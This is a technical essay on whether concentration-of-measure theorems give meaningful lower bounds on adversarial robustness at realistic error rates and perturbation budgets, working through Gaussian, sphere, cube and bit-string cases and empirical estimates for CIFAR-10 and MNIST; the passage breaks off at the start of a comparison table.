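# Do concentration-of-measure bounds on adversarial robustness say anything at realistic error rates?

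## What the bounds claim and when a bound is vacuous

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, and that a machine-learning classifier then mislabels. In the standard case, image classification, a network that sorts photographs into ten categories with few mistakes can fail on most of those photographs once an attacker can shift every pixel by three percent of its range. Researchers have proposed many defences, but adaptive attacks soon broke most of them. This led theorists to ask whether the vulnerability comes from training methods or from the geometry of the inputs.

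One geometric explanation of adversarial examples draws on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional probability distributions. In such a distribution, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that holds a fair share of it. If that set consists of a classifier's mistakes, nearly every input lies close to a mistake. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a general version: over a concentrated space, no classifier with a constant initial error (their example is 1/100) can withstand small perturbations. Here "constant" and "small" describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows without limit while the error rate stays fixed. A real image dataset has a fixed number of dimensions, a good classifier errs on a few percent of its images or fewer, and attackers keep their perturbations within an agreed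 limit. Whether the theorem implies anything at those numbers is a separate question, and opinion has become more skeptical. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, considers whether this geometry explains practical adversarial examples and answers "likely not by itself".

### Perturbations and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, here ranging from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image. Researchers usually measure its size with the L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one number, regardless of how many others change. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, measured in the stated norm.

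*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the budgets for a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in L∞ (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the budget is 4/255 in L∞. Work on MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits, usually allows 0.3 in L∞. This is a large budget, but the digits stay legible because they are nearly black and white.

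| Dataset | Numbers per image | L∞ budget | L2 length if every number shifts by the full L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (at 224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

The last column shows that the two CIFAR-10 budgets differ in strength. An attacker who uses the whole L∞ budget on every pixel value moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 budget. An attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly over the image changes each pixel value by 0.009, a little over two brightness steps. A bound in one norm therefore needs to be converted before it is compared with results in the other.

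Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. But *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detectors pick out the attacked images almost perfectly. If that is right, the realistic limit is smaller, and a concentration bound implies less at that limit than at 8/255.

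### The theorem and its proof

Let μ be the probability distribution of the inputs, c(x) the true label of an input x, and f(x) the classifier's label for x. The error set E contains every input with f(x) ≠ c(x), and its probability μ(E) is the error rate, α. For any set A, the expansion A(ε) contains every input within distance ε of A.

An attacker with budget ε can turn x into a mistake exactly when x lies within ε of some point in the error set E, that is, when x is in E(ε). The robust error is the probability that this holds for an input, μ(E(ε)). Most papers call it adversarial risk. When ε = 0, it equals the ordinary error rate.

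How small can it be? The concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that A(ε) can have when A ranges over all sets of probability at least α (strictly an infimum, since no single set need attain it). The error set is one of those sets, and therefore

robust error = μ(E(ε)) ≥ h(α, ε).

The right-hand side of the bound is the floor, or the lowest robust error a classifier with error rate α can have against a perturbation budget ε. It depends on the input distribution, the norm, α and ε. Architecture, training and the labelling task affect it only through α.

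*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states the result in this compact form. The 2018 proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues is longer, because the classical concentration function covers only sets of probability at least one half. That function, κ(b), is the greatest probability that can remain outside such a set after it is expanded by distance b. The proof first shows that if κ(b) is less than α, the robust error at budget b exceeds one half. If it did not, the set S of points outside E(b) would have probability at least one half, so its own expansion S(b) would miss less than α of the probability. Since E has probability α, it would overlap S(b), and some mistake would lie within b of a point in S. That point would then belong to E(b), which contradicts the definition of S. Once E(b) has probability above one half, the classical function applies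 to it directly, and expanding it by a further distance b′ with κ(b′) ≤ γ brings the robust error to at least 1 − γ.

The longer proof shows where the error rate enters. Many textbook inequalities cover only the expansion from half of the space to nearly all of it. Zhao gives one for the sphere in d dimensions: if a set holds at least half of the sphere, its expansion by r holds at least 1 − 2exp(−cdr²), where c is a universal constant. But in a balanced two-class problem, a classifier whose error set holds half of the inputs does no better than a coin toss. If a classifier errs on one percent of inputs, its error set must first expand from one percent to one half, and the inequality for half-sized sets bounds the distance this takes only when combined with an argument like the one above.

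No one can raise the floor without further assumptions. For any set A of probability α, a classifier that gives the true label outside A and a wrong one inside has robust error exactly μ(A(ε)). With a suitable choice of A, that error equals the floor or comes arbitrarily close to it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) puts this in terms of intrinsic robustness, the best robust accuracy open to any classifier with error rate at least α, which equals 1 − h(α, ε). Its estimate for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 is above 93 percent, so the floor there is below 7 percent. The classifier in this argument has the true labels built into it, and Prescott and colleagues note that finding such a classifier by training might be much harder.

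### No errors, no bound

The theorem can give a positive floor only if the error rate α is positive. If α = 0, the empty set is among the sets over which h takes its minimum, and its expansion is empty, so the floor is zero at every budget. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that any inputs lie near an error set of probability zero.

The theorem gives no reason to expect such a set to lie close to many inputs, but it may. Under a Gaussian distribution, a hyperplane through the centre has probability zero, yet a positive fraction of inputs lies within any given positive distance of it. A classifier that erred only on that hyperplane would therefore be vulnerable to small perturbations of those inputs.

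Whether a bound is vacuous at a realistic error rate therefore depends on how fast h(α, ε) rises as α increases from zero, with ε fixed at the budget in use. The rise can be very steep in the limit of many dimensions. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a broad class of concentrated spaces, even an error rate that shrinks as the dimension n grows is enough for almost total vulnerability, provided the rate shrinks more slowly than exponentially in n. They also proved that the necessary perturbations become vanishingly small relative to the typical size of an input. These limit results leave the constants open, and at 3,072 dimensions the constants determine whether reducing the error rate from five percent to one percent is a useful defence.

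### Which adversarial examples the theorem concerns

The proof counted an attack as successful when the altered input x′ landed in the error set, but much of the literature uses a different test. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classified the definitions by the label that f(x′) must differ from. The error-region definition uses the true label of the altered input, so an attack succeeds when f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The corrupted-instance definition uses the true label of the original input, so the condition is f(x′) ≠ c(x). The prediction-change definition uses the classifier's prediction on the original input, whether or not it was correct, so the condition is f(x′) ≠ f(x).

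The theorem covers only error-region adversarial examples. A perfect classifier has none of these at any perturbation budget, but it can have examples of the other two kinds wherever the true label changes within distance ε.

The definitions can give very different distances for the same classifier. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1", applied to strings of random bits. Suppose the true rule requires two particular bits, and the learned rule requires those two and eighteen others. By the paper's formula, changing the learned rule's answer takes ten flips on average, since about half of its twenty bits are 0. Reaching the error set takes at most two flips for nearly every string, because setting the two bits in the true rule to 1 makes the correct answer yes while the learned rule still answers no.

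If no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x), then the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree on every input. Prediction change agrees with them on inputs the classifier gets right. An input the classifier gets wrong counts as a failure under the first two definitions even at budget zero, but may not under prediction change, so the robust errors can differ by at most α.

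Benchmarks use the original label, as Croce and colleagues do, and choose budgets meant to preserve it. At those budgets, it is reasonable to treat the benchmark definition and the error-region definition as the same. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) calls the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice. They differ at a budget large enough to turn a 3 into an 8. If the classifier still calls the altered image a 3, the theorem counts it as an adversarial example, but no benchmark would score it as a successful attack. The error-region definition also assumes that every input, altered or not, has one definite true label, and Prescott and colleagues note that it does not cover tasks with partly random labels.

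### How a true bound can be empty

A bound is vacuous when it is true but rules out nothing of interest at the budgets in use. This happens in three ways, and each is diagnosed differently.

The floor may be barely above the error rate. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is 10 in its widest direction, the budget is 0.5 in L2, and the classifier errs on 5 percent of inputs. The exact formula for Gaussian distributions then gives a floor of about 5.5 percent. For a sense of scale, the top CIFAR-10 entry on an early version of the Croce and colleagues leaderboard erred on 7.8 percent of clean images and on 33.4 percent under attack at L∞ 8/255. A floor half a point above the error rate would explain almost none of a gap that large. Such a floor is still informative when it is exact, because some classifier attains it, so the geometry of the inputs does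 not rule out robustness at that error rate.

A bound may also guarantee a high robust error only at distances beyond the attacker's budget. The median radius is the budget at which the floor on robust error reaches 50 percent. For random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculated a median radius of about 1.17√n flips at an error rate of 1 percent. With n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is 65 flips, or 2 percent of the bits. This share tends to zero as n grows, which is why the result looks so strong in the limit. In Euclidean distance, however, 65 flips come to 8.1, sixteen times the L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Even a single flip has length 1 and exceeds that budget, so the floor for bit strings at 0.5 is exactly the error rate. Images are not random bit strings, and the comparison only illustrates that changing a small fraction of the coordinates can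 produce a large distance.

Finally, a bound is vacuous if the formula returns a number at or below zero, since no probability is negative. Mahloujifar and colleagues quote in their 2018 paper a general inequality for inputs with independent coordinates: if an attacker may change b of the n coordinates, the robust error is at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/α. For the same bit strings, the same 1 percent error rate and the same 65 flips, this gives about −24, and it does not become positive until b reaches 119. Diochnos and colleagues calculated that the lowest possible robust error at 65 flips is in fact 50 percent, so the negative value here comes from the weakness of the inequality and is not evidence about the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues evaluated a related bound, which does not require the classifier to make errors, using estimates from three collections of real images, and the result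 was also below zero.

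## How the forced distance depends on the error rate in idealised spaces

The floor has an exact formula when the inputs are Gaussian and the budget is measured in L2. Images are not Gaussian, but the formula shows how the error rate, the spread of the inputs and the budget together determine the floor. Most published bounds for other spaces are variations on this formula.

### The Gaussian case

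Suppose that each of the n numbers in an input varies independently, with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation σ. The error set that expands most slowly among all sets of probability α determines the floor. That set is a half-space, which consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved this in 1974 and Borell in 1975, and the result is called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) notes that no other shape expands as slowly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the intuition using volume instead of probability. A tiny expansion adds a thin band around the surface of a set, so the set that expands most slowly is a ball, which has the least surface for its volume.

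The expansion of a half-space is easy to calculate. Let the error set contain every input whose first coordinate x₁ is at most t. Its probability is Φ(t/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so an error rate of α requires t = σΦ⁻¹(α). An attacker with budget ε can lower x₁ by at most ε. The expansion therefore contains every input with x₁ ≤ t + ε, and its probability is the floor:

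h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

The floor reaches 50 percent when the expression inside Φ equals zero, so the median radius is −σΦ⁻¹(α). (Φ⁻¹(α) is negative for error rates below one half, which makes the radius positive.)

This example uses n = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and σ = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range. The L2 budget of 0.5 is then two standard deviations.

| Error rate | Median radius | Median radius when σ = 0.25 | Floor at L2 budget 0.5 when σ = 0.25 |
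|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.32 | 76% |
| 5% | 1.64σ | 0.41 | 64% |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.58 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.77 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 0.93 | 4.3% |

These lower bounds are substantial. Any classifier that errs on 1 percent of such inputs would fail on at least 37 percent of inputs under attacks of size 2σ. The minimum of 37 percent occurs when the errors form a half-space. If the same 1 percent formed a ball around the centre of the distribution, the classifier would fail on about 69 percent. In high dimensions, an input's distance from the centre has a standard deviation of only about 0.71σ, so moving the ball's boundary outward by 2σ takes in more of the probability than moving a flat boundary by 2σ.

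### How slowly the distance grows

Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent adds 1.04σ to the median radius. The next tenfold reduction adds 0.76σ, and the one after that adds 0.63σ. Doubling the radius at 1 percent error would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

The reason is the shape of the Gaussian tail. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) quotes bounds on this tail. For x ≥ 0, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x is e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) multiplied by a factor between 2/(x + √(x² + 4)) and 2/(x + √(x² + 8/π)). Setting that probability equal to α and taking natural logarithms shows that log(1/α) is x²/2 plus a term that grows only like log x. The median radius is therefore close to σ√(2 log(1/α)) for very small α. This approximation is poor at practical error rates. It gives 3.03σ at 1 percent error, where the exact value is 2.33σ,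 and it is still 11 percent too high at one error in a million.

Better accuracy can still help against a fixed budget, even though the forced distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. In the table, cutting the error rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the floor from 64 percent to 14 percent. But the floor falls more slowly than the error rate, so it is 13 times the error rate at 5 percent error, 37 times at 1 percent and 138 times at 0.1 percent. A very accurate classifier on such data could therefore still look surprisingly fragile relative to its clean error rate.

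### What "small" means in these theorems

The Gaussian formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. With σ = 0.25 and a 1 percent error rate, the median radius is 0.58 whether an input has 3,072 dimensions or a million.

A typical input's distance from the centre does grow with the dimension. It is close to σ√n, which is 13.9 for n = 3,072 and 97 for an ImageNet picture, where n = 150,528. The median radius is 4.2 percent of that distance in the first case and 0.6 percent in the second. In the limit theorems, this ratio becomes vanishingly small. It shrinks only because the distance from the centre grows, so an attacker with a fixed L2 budget gains nothing from it.

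Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) adopt this convention explicitly in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. They consider a budget proportional to √n reasonable because the cube containing all images with n pixel values has an L2 diameter of √n. Their illustration uses an L2 budget of 10, twenty times the CIFAR-10 benchmark limit, though on larger images than CIFAR-10's. Whether such a perturbation counts as small depends on the application. A result proved for budgets that grow like √n does not carry over to a benchmark whose budget stays at 0.5.

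### The sphere, and an experiment with two of them

On a sphere of radius 1, the ratio equals the distance, so the distance itself shrinks as n grows. The error set that stays farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a flat boundary. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. Substituting 1/√n for σ gives a median radius of about −Φ⁻¹(α)/√n. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1 percent of the surface begins at a latitude of about 78 degrees, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, such a cap begins at about 6 degrees, so almost every point on the sphere is near the cap's edge or in the opposite hemisphere near the equator.

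Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested whether trained networks come near this limit. The task was to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The true label of every point and the exact distribution are known. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million more.

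The attack kept each altered point on its original sphere, so its true label could not change. It still found errors, and the nearest one it found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Networks trained in fewer than 100 dimensions reached a stage where the attack found no errors, although a failed attack does not prove that there were none.

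At an error rate of one in ten million, the formula allows an average distance of up to about 0.23. The measured distance was 0.18, and the true average may be lower because the attack may not find the nearest error. If the errors formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, the cap would hold about 3 points in 100,000, or roughly 300 of the 10 million test points from the inner sphere. The network made no errors on those test points, so its errors were arranged less favourably for robustness than in a cap. Even so, the bound uses only the error rate and comes within about a quarter of the measured distance.

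In a larger comparison, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with error rates high enough to measure directly. The networks used three architectures, from a simple quadratic model to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, and training sets of five sizes. Gilmer and colleagues plotted the average distance to an error against the error rate at several stages of training. All the networks stayed close to the theoretical curve, and measurement noise made a few appear slightly above it. The error rate therefore accounts for nearly all of the vulnerability on this dataset.

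The quadratic model's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and the model classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients lie in a certain interval. When trained on an unlimited supply of points, the model met this condition and had no adversarial examples. When trained on one million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its coefficients lay outside the interval and it had adversarial examples. No test set of feasible size can distinguish these two models, but the theorem gives a bound only for the second, because its true error rate is above zero.

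The perturbations in this experiment are not small by the standards of image benchmarks. A distance of 0.18 is 18 percent of the length of an input, whereas the budget of 0.5 in the Gaussian example above was 3.6 percent of the typical distance from the centre.

### The cube and bit strings

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images fill part of a cube, not a sphere or an unbounded Gaussian cloud. Shafahi and colleagues derived a bound for inputs spread evenly over the cube by comparing it with a Gaussian. Take a standard Gaussian vector and replace each coordinate z by Φ(z). The result is uniform on the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by at least that factor. A step of length √(2π)ε in the Gaussian space therefore becomes a step of at most ε in the cube, and the Gaussian inequality gives

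robust error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + √(2π)ε).

This is the Gaussian formula with σ replaced by 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. I will call the length in that position the effective scale, s, so the floor equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/s). A larger effective scale gives a weaker bound.

At an L2 budget of 0.5, the cube bound forces a robust error of at least 35 percent when the error rate is 5 percent, 14 percent when it is 1 percent and 3.3 percent when it is 0.1 percent. The true floor may be higher, because comparing the cube with a Gaussian loosens the bound. A specific error set shows how much higher it could be at an error rate of 1 percent. If a classifier errs only on the darkest 1 percent of images, measured by the sum of all pixel values, an L2 budget of 0.5 expands this set to about 28 percent of images, because uniform inputs have a standard deviation of 0.29 in the direction of overall brightness. The floor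 at 1 percent error therefore lies between 14 and 28 percent. No exact formula is available because, as Shafahi and colleagues explain, the shape that expands most slowly in a cube depends on both its volume and the budget, if such a shape exists at all.

If pixels can only be fully on or fully off, the inputs are bit strings and the natural measure of a perturbation is the number of bits flipped. Diochnos and colleagues showed that raising the robust error from α to α′ takes about √n(Φ⁻¹(α′) − Φ⁻¹(α))/2 flips when n is large. The slowest-expanding sets here are Hamming balls, which contain all strings within a certain number of flips of some centre. A random string's distance from the centre has a standard deviation of √n/2, which explains that factor in the expression. At 1 percent error and n = 3,072, the expression gives the 65 flips quoted earlier for a robust error of 50 percent, and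 about 130 flips for 99 percent.

A Gaussian with the same standard deviation per coordinate, 0.5, has a median radius of only 1.16 in L2, while 65 flips have an L2 length of 8.1. Both attackers need to change the sum of the coordinates by about 65. The Gaussian attacker does this by moving all 3,072 coordinates by 0.021 each, which keeps the L2 distance small. A bit can only change by 1, so the other attacker has to flip 65 of them. L2 bounds in high dimensions are strong largely because a perturbation can be spread over many coordinates.

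| Error rate | Cube, L2 (upper limit on the median radius) | Unit sphere, n = 3,072 | Bit strings, n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.023 | 36 flips |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.030 | 46 flips |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.042 | 65 flips |
| 0.1% | 1.23 | 0.056 | 86 flips |

Every column rises in the same proportions, because each is −Φ⁻¹(α) times a constant that depends on the space. The sphere's distances look small only because its radius is 1.

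### A theorem for many distributions at once

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a bound that covers Gaussians, spheres and many other distributions together. It applies to one class at a time, so α here is the error rate on inputs of that class. The theorem assumes that the distribution μ of those inputs satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality: for every other distribution ν with a density relative to μ,

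W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

The left side is the minimum root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. KL is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much ν differs from μ. The constant σ acts like a standard deviation. For a Gaussian whose standard deviation varies with direction, σ is the largest one, and for a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, it is r/√(n − 1).

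Let ε* = σ√(2 log(1/α)). The theorem states that if the budget ε is at least ε*, the robust accuracy is at most the smaller of 1 − α and

exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)).

Distances are measured along the surface that the data occupy, which for data filling ordinary flat space means L2.

The short proof in Dohmatob's lecture *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2019) compares inputs in the error set with inputs outside its expansion. Any point of one group is at least ε from any point of the other, so the transport distance between their distributions (how far probability must move to turn one into the other) is at least ε. By the triangle inequality, the transport distances from these two distributions to the full distribution μ must add up to at least ε. Talagrand's inequality bounds the distance between the error set's distribution and μ by σ√(2 log(1/α)), because restricting μ to a set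 of probability α produces a relative entropy of log(1/α). Likewise, the distance between μ and the distribution of inputs outside the expansion is at most σ√(2 log(1/q)), where q is the probability of those inputs. The two bounds must therefore add up to at least ε, and solving for q gives the theorem.

This more general result has a weaker constant. At the threshold ε*, the exponential equals 1, so the theorem gives no tighter bound on robust accuracy than the clean accuracy. It guarantees that robust accuracy falls to 50 percent only when the budget exceeds the threshold by 1.18σ. At 1 percent error, the total budget is 4.21σ, compared with the exact Gaussian value of 2.33σ. Dohmatob's paper replaces √(2 log(1/α)) with Φ⁻¹(1 − α) in several places and describes the approximation as very crude, which matters for numerical estimates.

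In the worked example with σ = 0.25, the budget of 0.5 equals 2σ. The threshold in Dohmatob's theorem is larger than this for every error rate below 13.5 percent, so the theorem gives no bound for a classifier with 5 percent error. For the same classifier, the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound of 64 percent on adversarial error. The lack of a bound from the general theorem therefore does not show that the geometry is harmless.

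### Why the bounds are weak under L∞

Most benchmark results use L∞ budgets, for which the bounds in idealised spaces imply little additional error. The cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues has the same form for L∞ as for L2. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an error rate of 1 percent, it implies an error rate under attack of at least about 1.2 percent. Shafahi and colleagues remark that the L∞ version seems oddly weak.

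A better proof could not raise the 1.2 percent bound much. Suppose a classifier errs only when one particular pixel value is below 0.01, a slab containing 1 percent of inputs. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can reach the slab only if that pixel value is below 0.041. The robust error is therefore 4.1 percent, and no valid lower bound can exceed that. A box-shaped error set gives a lower robust error. If the classifier errs only when four particular pixel values are all below 0.316, it still errs on 1 percent of inputs, but the attacker can reach the box from only 1.46 percent of inputs. The minimum robust error at a 1 percent error rate is thus between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

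The attacker in this example may shift all 3,072 values at once, but this doesn't help when the errors depend on only one or four pixels. The same is true of Gaussian inputs. Prescott and colleagues proved that when the coordinates are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the slowest-expanding set under L∞ is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to one coordinate axis. The floor is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ), as in L2, but ε is now the much smaller L∞ budget. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 8/255, the floor is 6.4 percent at 5 percent error and 1.4 percent at 1 percent error.

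An attacker with L∞ budget ε can make every perturbation of L2 length up to ε, so the L2 floor at ε also holds for L∞. The largest L2 length within that budget is √n·ε, but the L2 bound cannot be applied at that length, because the attacker can make only some of the perturbations that long, and reaching the error set may require one of the others.

A corollary in Dohmatob's paper conflicts with this. For data in flat space, it divides the threshold by √n under L∞. Applied to the Gaussian example at 1 percent error and 8/255, it implies that every classifier has a robust accuracy below 0.05 percent. A classifier whose errors form the half-space of Prescott and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 98.6 percent on the same inputs, so the corollary cannot hold as stated. Dohmatob also trained a network on MNIST to 98 percent accuracy and found that its accuracy fell sharply once the L∞ budget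 passed a certain point. He ,takes this as agreement with the corollary, but the vulnerability of one trained network is not evidence of a limit on all classifiers.

### One wide direction is enough to weaken the bound

All the examples so far treat the coordinates as independent. Prescott and colleagues extended the Gaussian inequality to coordinates that vary together, with any covariance matrix Σ (the table of variances and covariances that describes the spread in every direction). For an Lp norm with p ≥ 2, including L∞, their theorem states that

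robust error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ).

Here Σ^(1/2) is the matrix that turns a standard Gaussian into one with covariance Σ, and its induced p-norm, ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Lp length. The argument resembles the one for the cube. The matrix multiplies the length of a step in the standard Gaussian space by at most this factor, so an attacker with budget ε can make at least every step of length up to ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ in that space.

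In L2, the factor is the standard deviation of the inputs in their widest direction, and the bound is exact. The slowest-expanding error set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction. The errors lie at one end of the distribution in that direction, so an attacker who starts from a typical input has to move that way to reach them. Moving in any of the thousands of narrow directions leaves the input just as far from the boundary.

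If each image in the earlier example of 3,072 independent pixel values with σ = 0.25 also gets a random brightness shift, the same for all its pixels and with a standard deviation of 0.09, the standard deviation of a single pixel rises only from 0.25 to 0.27. But because the shift moves all the pixels together, the standard deviation in the direction of overall brightness rises twentyfold, to about 5.0. At 1 percent error, the floor for an L2 budget of 0.5 falls from 37 percent to 1.3 percent, and the median radius rises from 0.58 to 11.6. A classifier that erred only on the darkest 1 percent of these images would attain the floor. The brightness shift accounts for little more than a tenth of the total variance, and the rest has no effect on the bound.

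Under L∞ the inequality is generally not exact, and Prescott and colleagues say it is usually hard to determine whether any set attains it. For the images with the brightness shift, the induced norm is again about 5.0, so an error set of 1 percent must expand to at least 1.02 percent at 8/255. A half-space that depends on a single pixel expands to 1.36 percent, so the true minimum lies between these two figures. Correlations between pixels cannot raise that minimum above 1.36 percent, because the expansion of a one-pixel half-space depends only on how that pixel varies.

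The L2 bound is thus strong only when the inputs have no direction of large variance. Natural images vary greatly in brightness and in other broad patterns across many pixels, so searches for half-spaces that expand slowly in image data start from these directions.

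## How far error sets must expand in real image datasets

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural images, so nobody can calculate the floor for CIFAR-10 exactly. But two studies have shown that it is low by searching real datasets for sets that expand slowly.

### What one slowly expanding set proves

Because the floor h(α, ε) is a minimum over all sets of probability at least α, any one of these sets gives an upper bound on it. If a set A has probability at least α and its expansion A(ε) has probability β, then h(α, ε) is at most β. Proving that the floor is high requires a result that holds for every such set.

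β also caps every lower bound on robust error that uses only the error rate and the input distribution, because a classifier that errs exactly on A has a robust error of β. If β is only slightly above α, all such bounds are vacuous at that perturbation budget, including any not yet discovered.

A cap for one error rate also holds at lower error rates, because a set with 5 percent of the images is among the sets with at least 1 percent. However, it constrains the increase less at those lower rates. A cap of 6 percent is only slightly above an error rate of 5 percent, but at an error rate of 1 percent it does not rule out an unavoidable sixfold increase.

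This argument holds even if the search is poor. If the search misses the slowest-expanding set, the cap is too high and the true floor is even lower. A bound can exceed the cap only if it assumes something about the classifier beyond its error rate, such as that its mistakes fall on images whose labels people find uncertain.

### Searching with boxes and balls

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a set that contains 1 percent of MNIST and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a general method that also handles a fixed perturbation budget and the L∞ norm.

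A dataset is only a sample from the distribution, which makes the required expansion hard to measure. If the search could use any set, it could choose 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as isolated points. Two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 8/255 at some pixel, so expanding the set by that amount would add no other images from the dataset, and the measured floor would equal the error rate. But new images would almost never land on those 500 points, so we would learn nothing about the distribution.

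Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore searched only families of sets simple enough that, with enough images, the share of the sample in each set is close to its true probability for all the sets at once. The expanded sets must be simple in the same way, which rules out many flexible families. When the group tried sets defined by a neural network, the small expansions on the training images did not carry over to test images.

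For L∞, they used sets made up of everything outside T boxes, where a box sets a separate range for each pixel value. For L2, they used unions of T balls. They proved that as T grows, the smallest expansion within the family converges to the true h(α, ε) with probability 1, provided that the sample contains at least T⁴ images and h does not jump at α. Enough boxes or balls can approximate any set, and the sample grows fast enough to prevent overfitting.

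The convergence theorem assumes that someone finds the best set in the family, but this is a combinatorial problem too hard to solve exactly. The group used heuristics, so the theorem does not guarantee that the published numbers are near the true minimum.

The L∞ heuristic treats outliers as the errors. It ranks the training images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, keeps a share of them with the smallest distances, and groups these into T clusters. It then encloses each cluster in the smallest box around the cluster's centre and widens the box by ε on every side. The error set is everything outside the widened boxes. A perturbation of at most ε cannot move an image from inside an original box to outside the widened one, so the expanded error set contains only images outside the original boxes. A binary search adjusts the share of images kept until the error set holds just over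 α of the sample.

Under L2, the heuristic places balls one at a time, each centred on a training image. At each step, it picks the centre and radius for which the expansion adds the fewest new images.

On CIFAR-10, with 40 boxes and an L∞ budget of 8/255, an error set containing 5.94 percent of the test images expanded to 18.13 percent. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, an error set containing 1.15 percent expanded to 7.24 percent. The L2 expansions on CIFAR-10 were much smaller. The next table compares them with those Mahloujifar and colleagues reported for half-spaces found by the method of Gilmer and colleagues. Each entry gives the percentage of test images in the error set and then in its expansion.

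| Dataset | L2 budget | Balls | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2453 | 5.16 → 5.53 | 5.27 → 5.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4905 | 5.14 → 5.83 | 5.27 → 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9810 | 5.12 → 6.56 | 5.27 → 6.47 |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.07 → 2.19 | 1.18 → 3.92 |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 1.02 → 4.15 | 1.18 → 9.73 |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.07 → 10.09 | 1.18 → 23.40 |

The L2 budgets come from L∞ budgets through the rule ε₂ = √(n/π)·ε∞, which gives the two balls roughly the same volume. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.4905 corresponds to an L∞ budget of 4/255, and 0.981 corresponds to 8/255.

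For CIFAR-10 at the benchmark's L2 budget of about 0.5, the 2019 study had already shown that no bound based on the error rate alone can prove that a classifier with 5 percent error must have a robust error above 5.83 percent. The L∞ results did not rule out a larger effect, since an increase from 6 to 18 percent would be substantial if it were unavoidable.

### The comparison with trained networks in 2019

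In 2018, Madry, Makelov and colleagues published two well-known robust networks that they had trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated their search at roughly the error rates of those networks.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network: clean error, error under attack | Error set found by the search: size, expansion |
|---|---|---|
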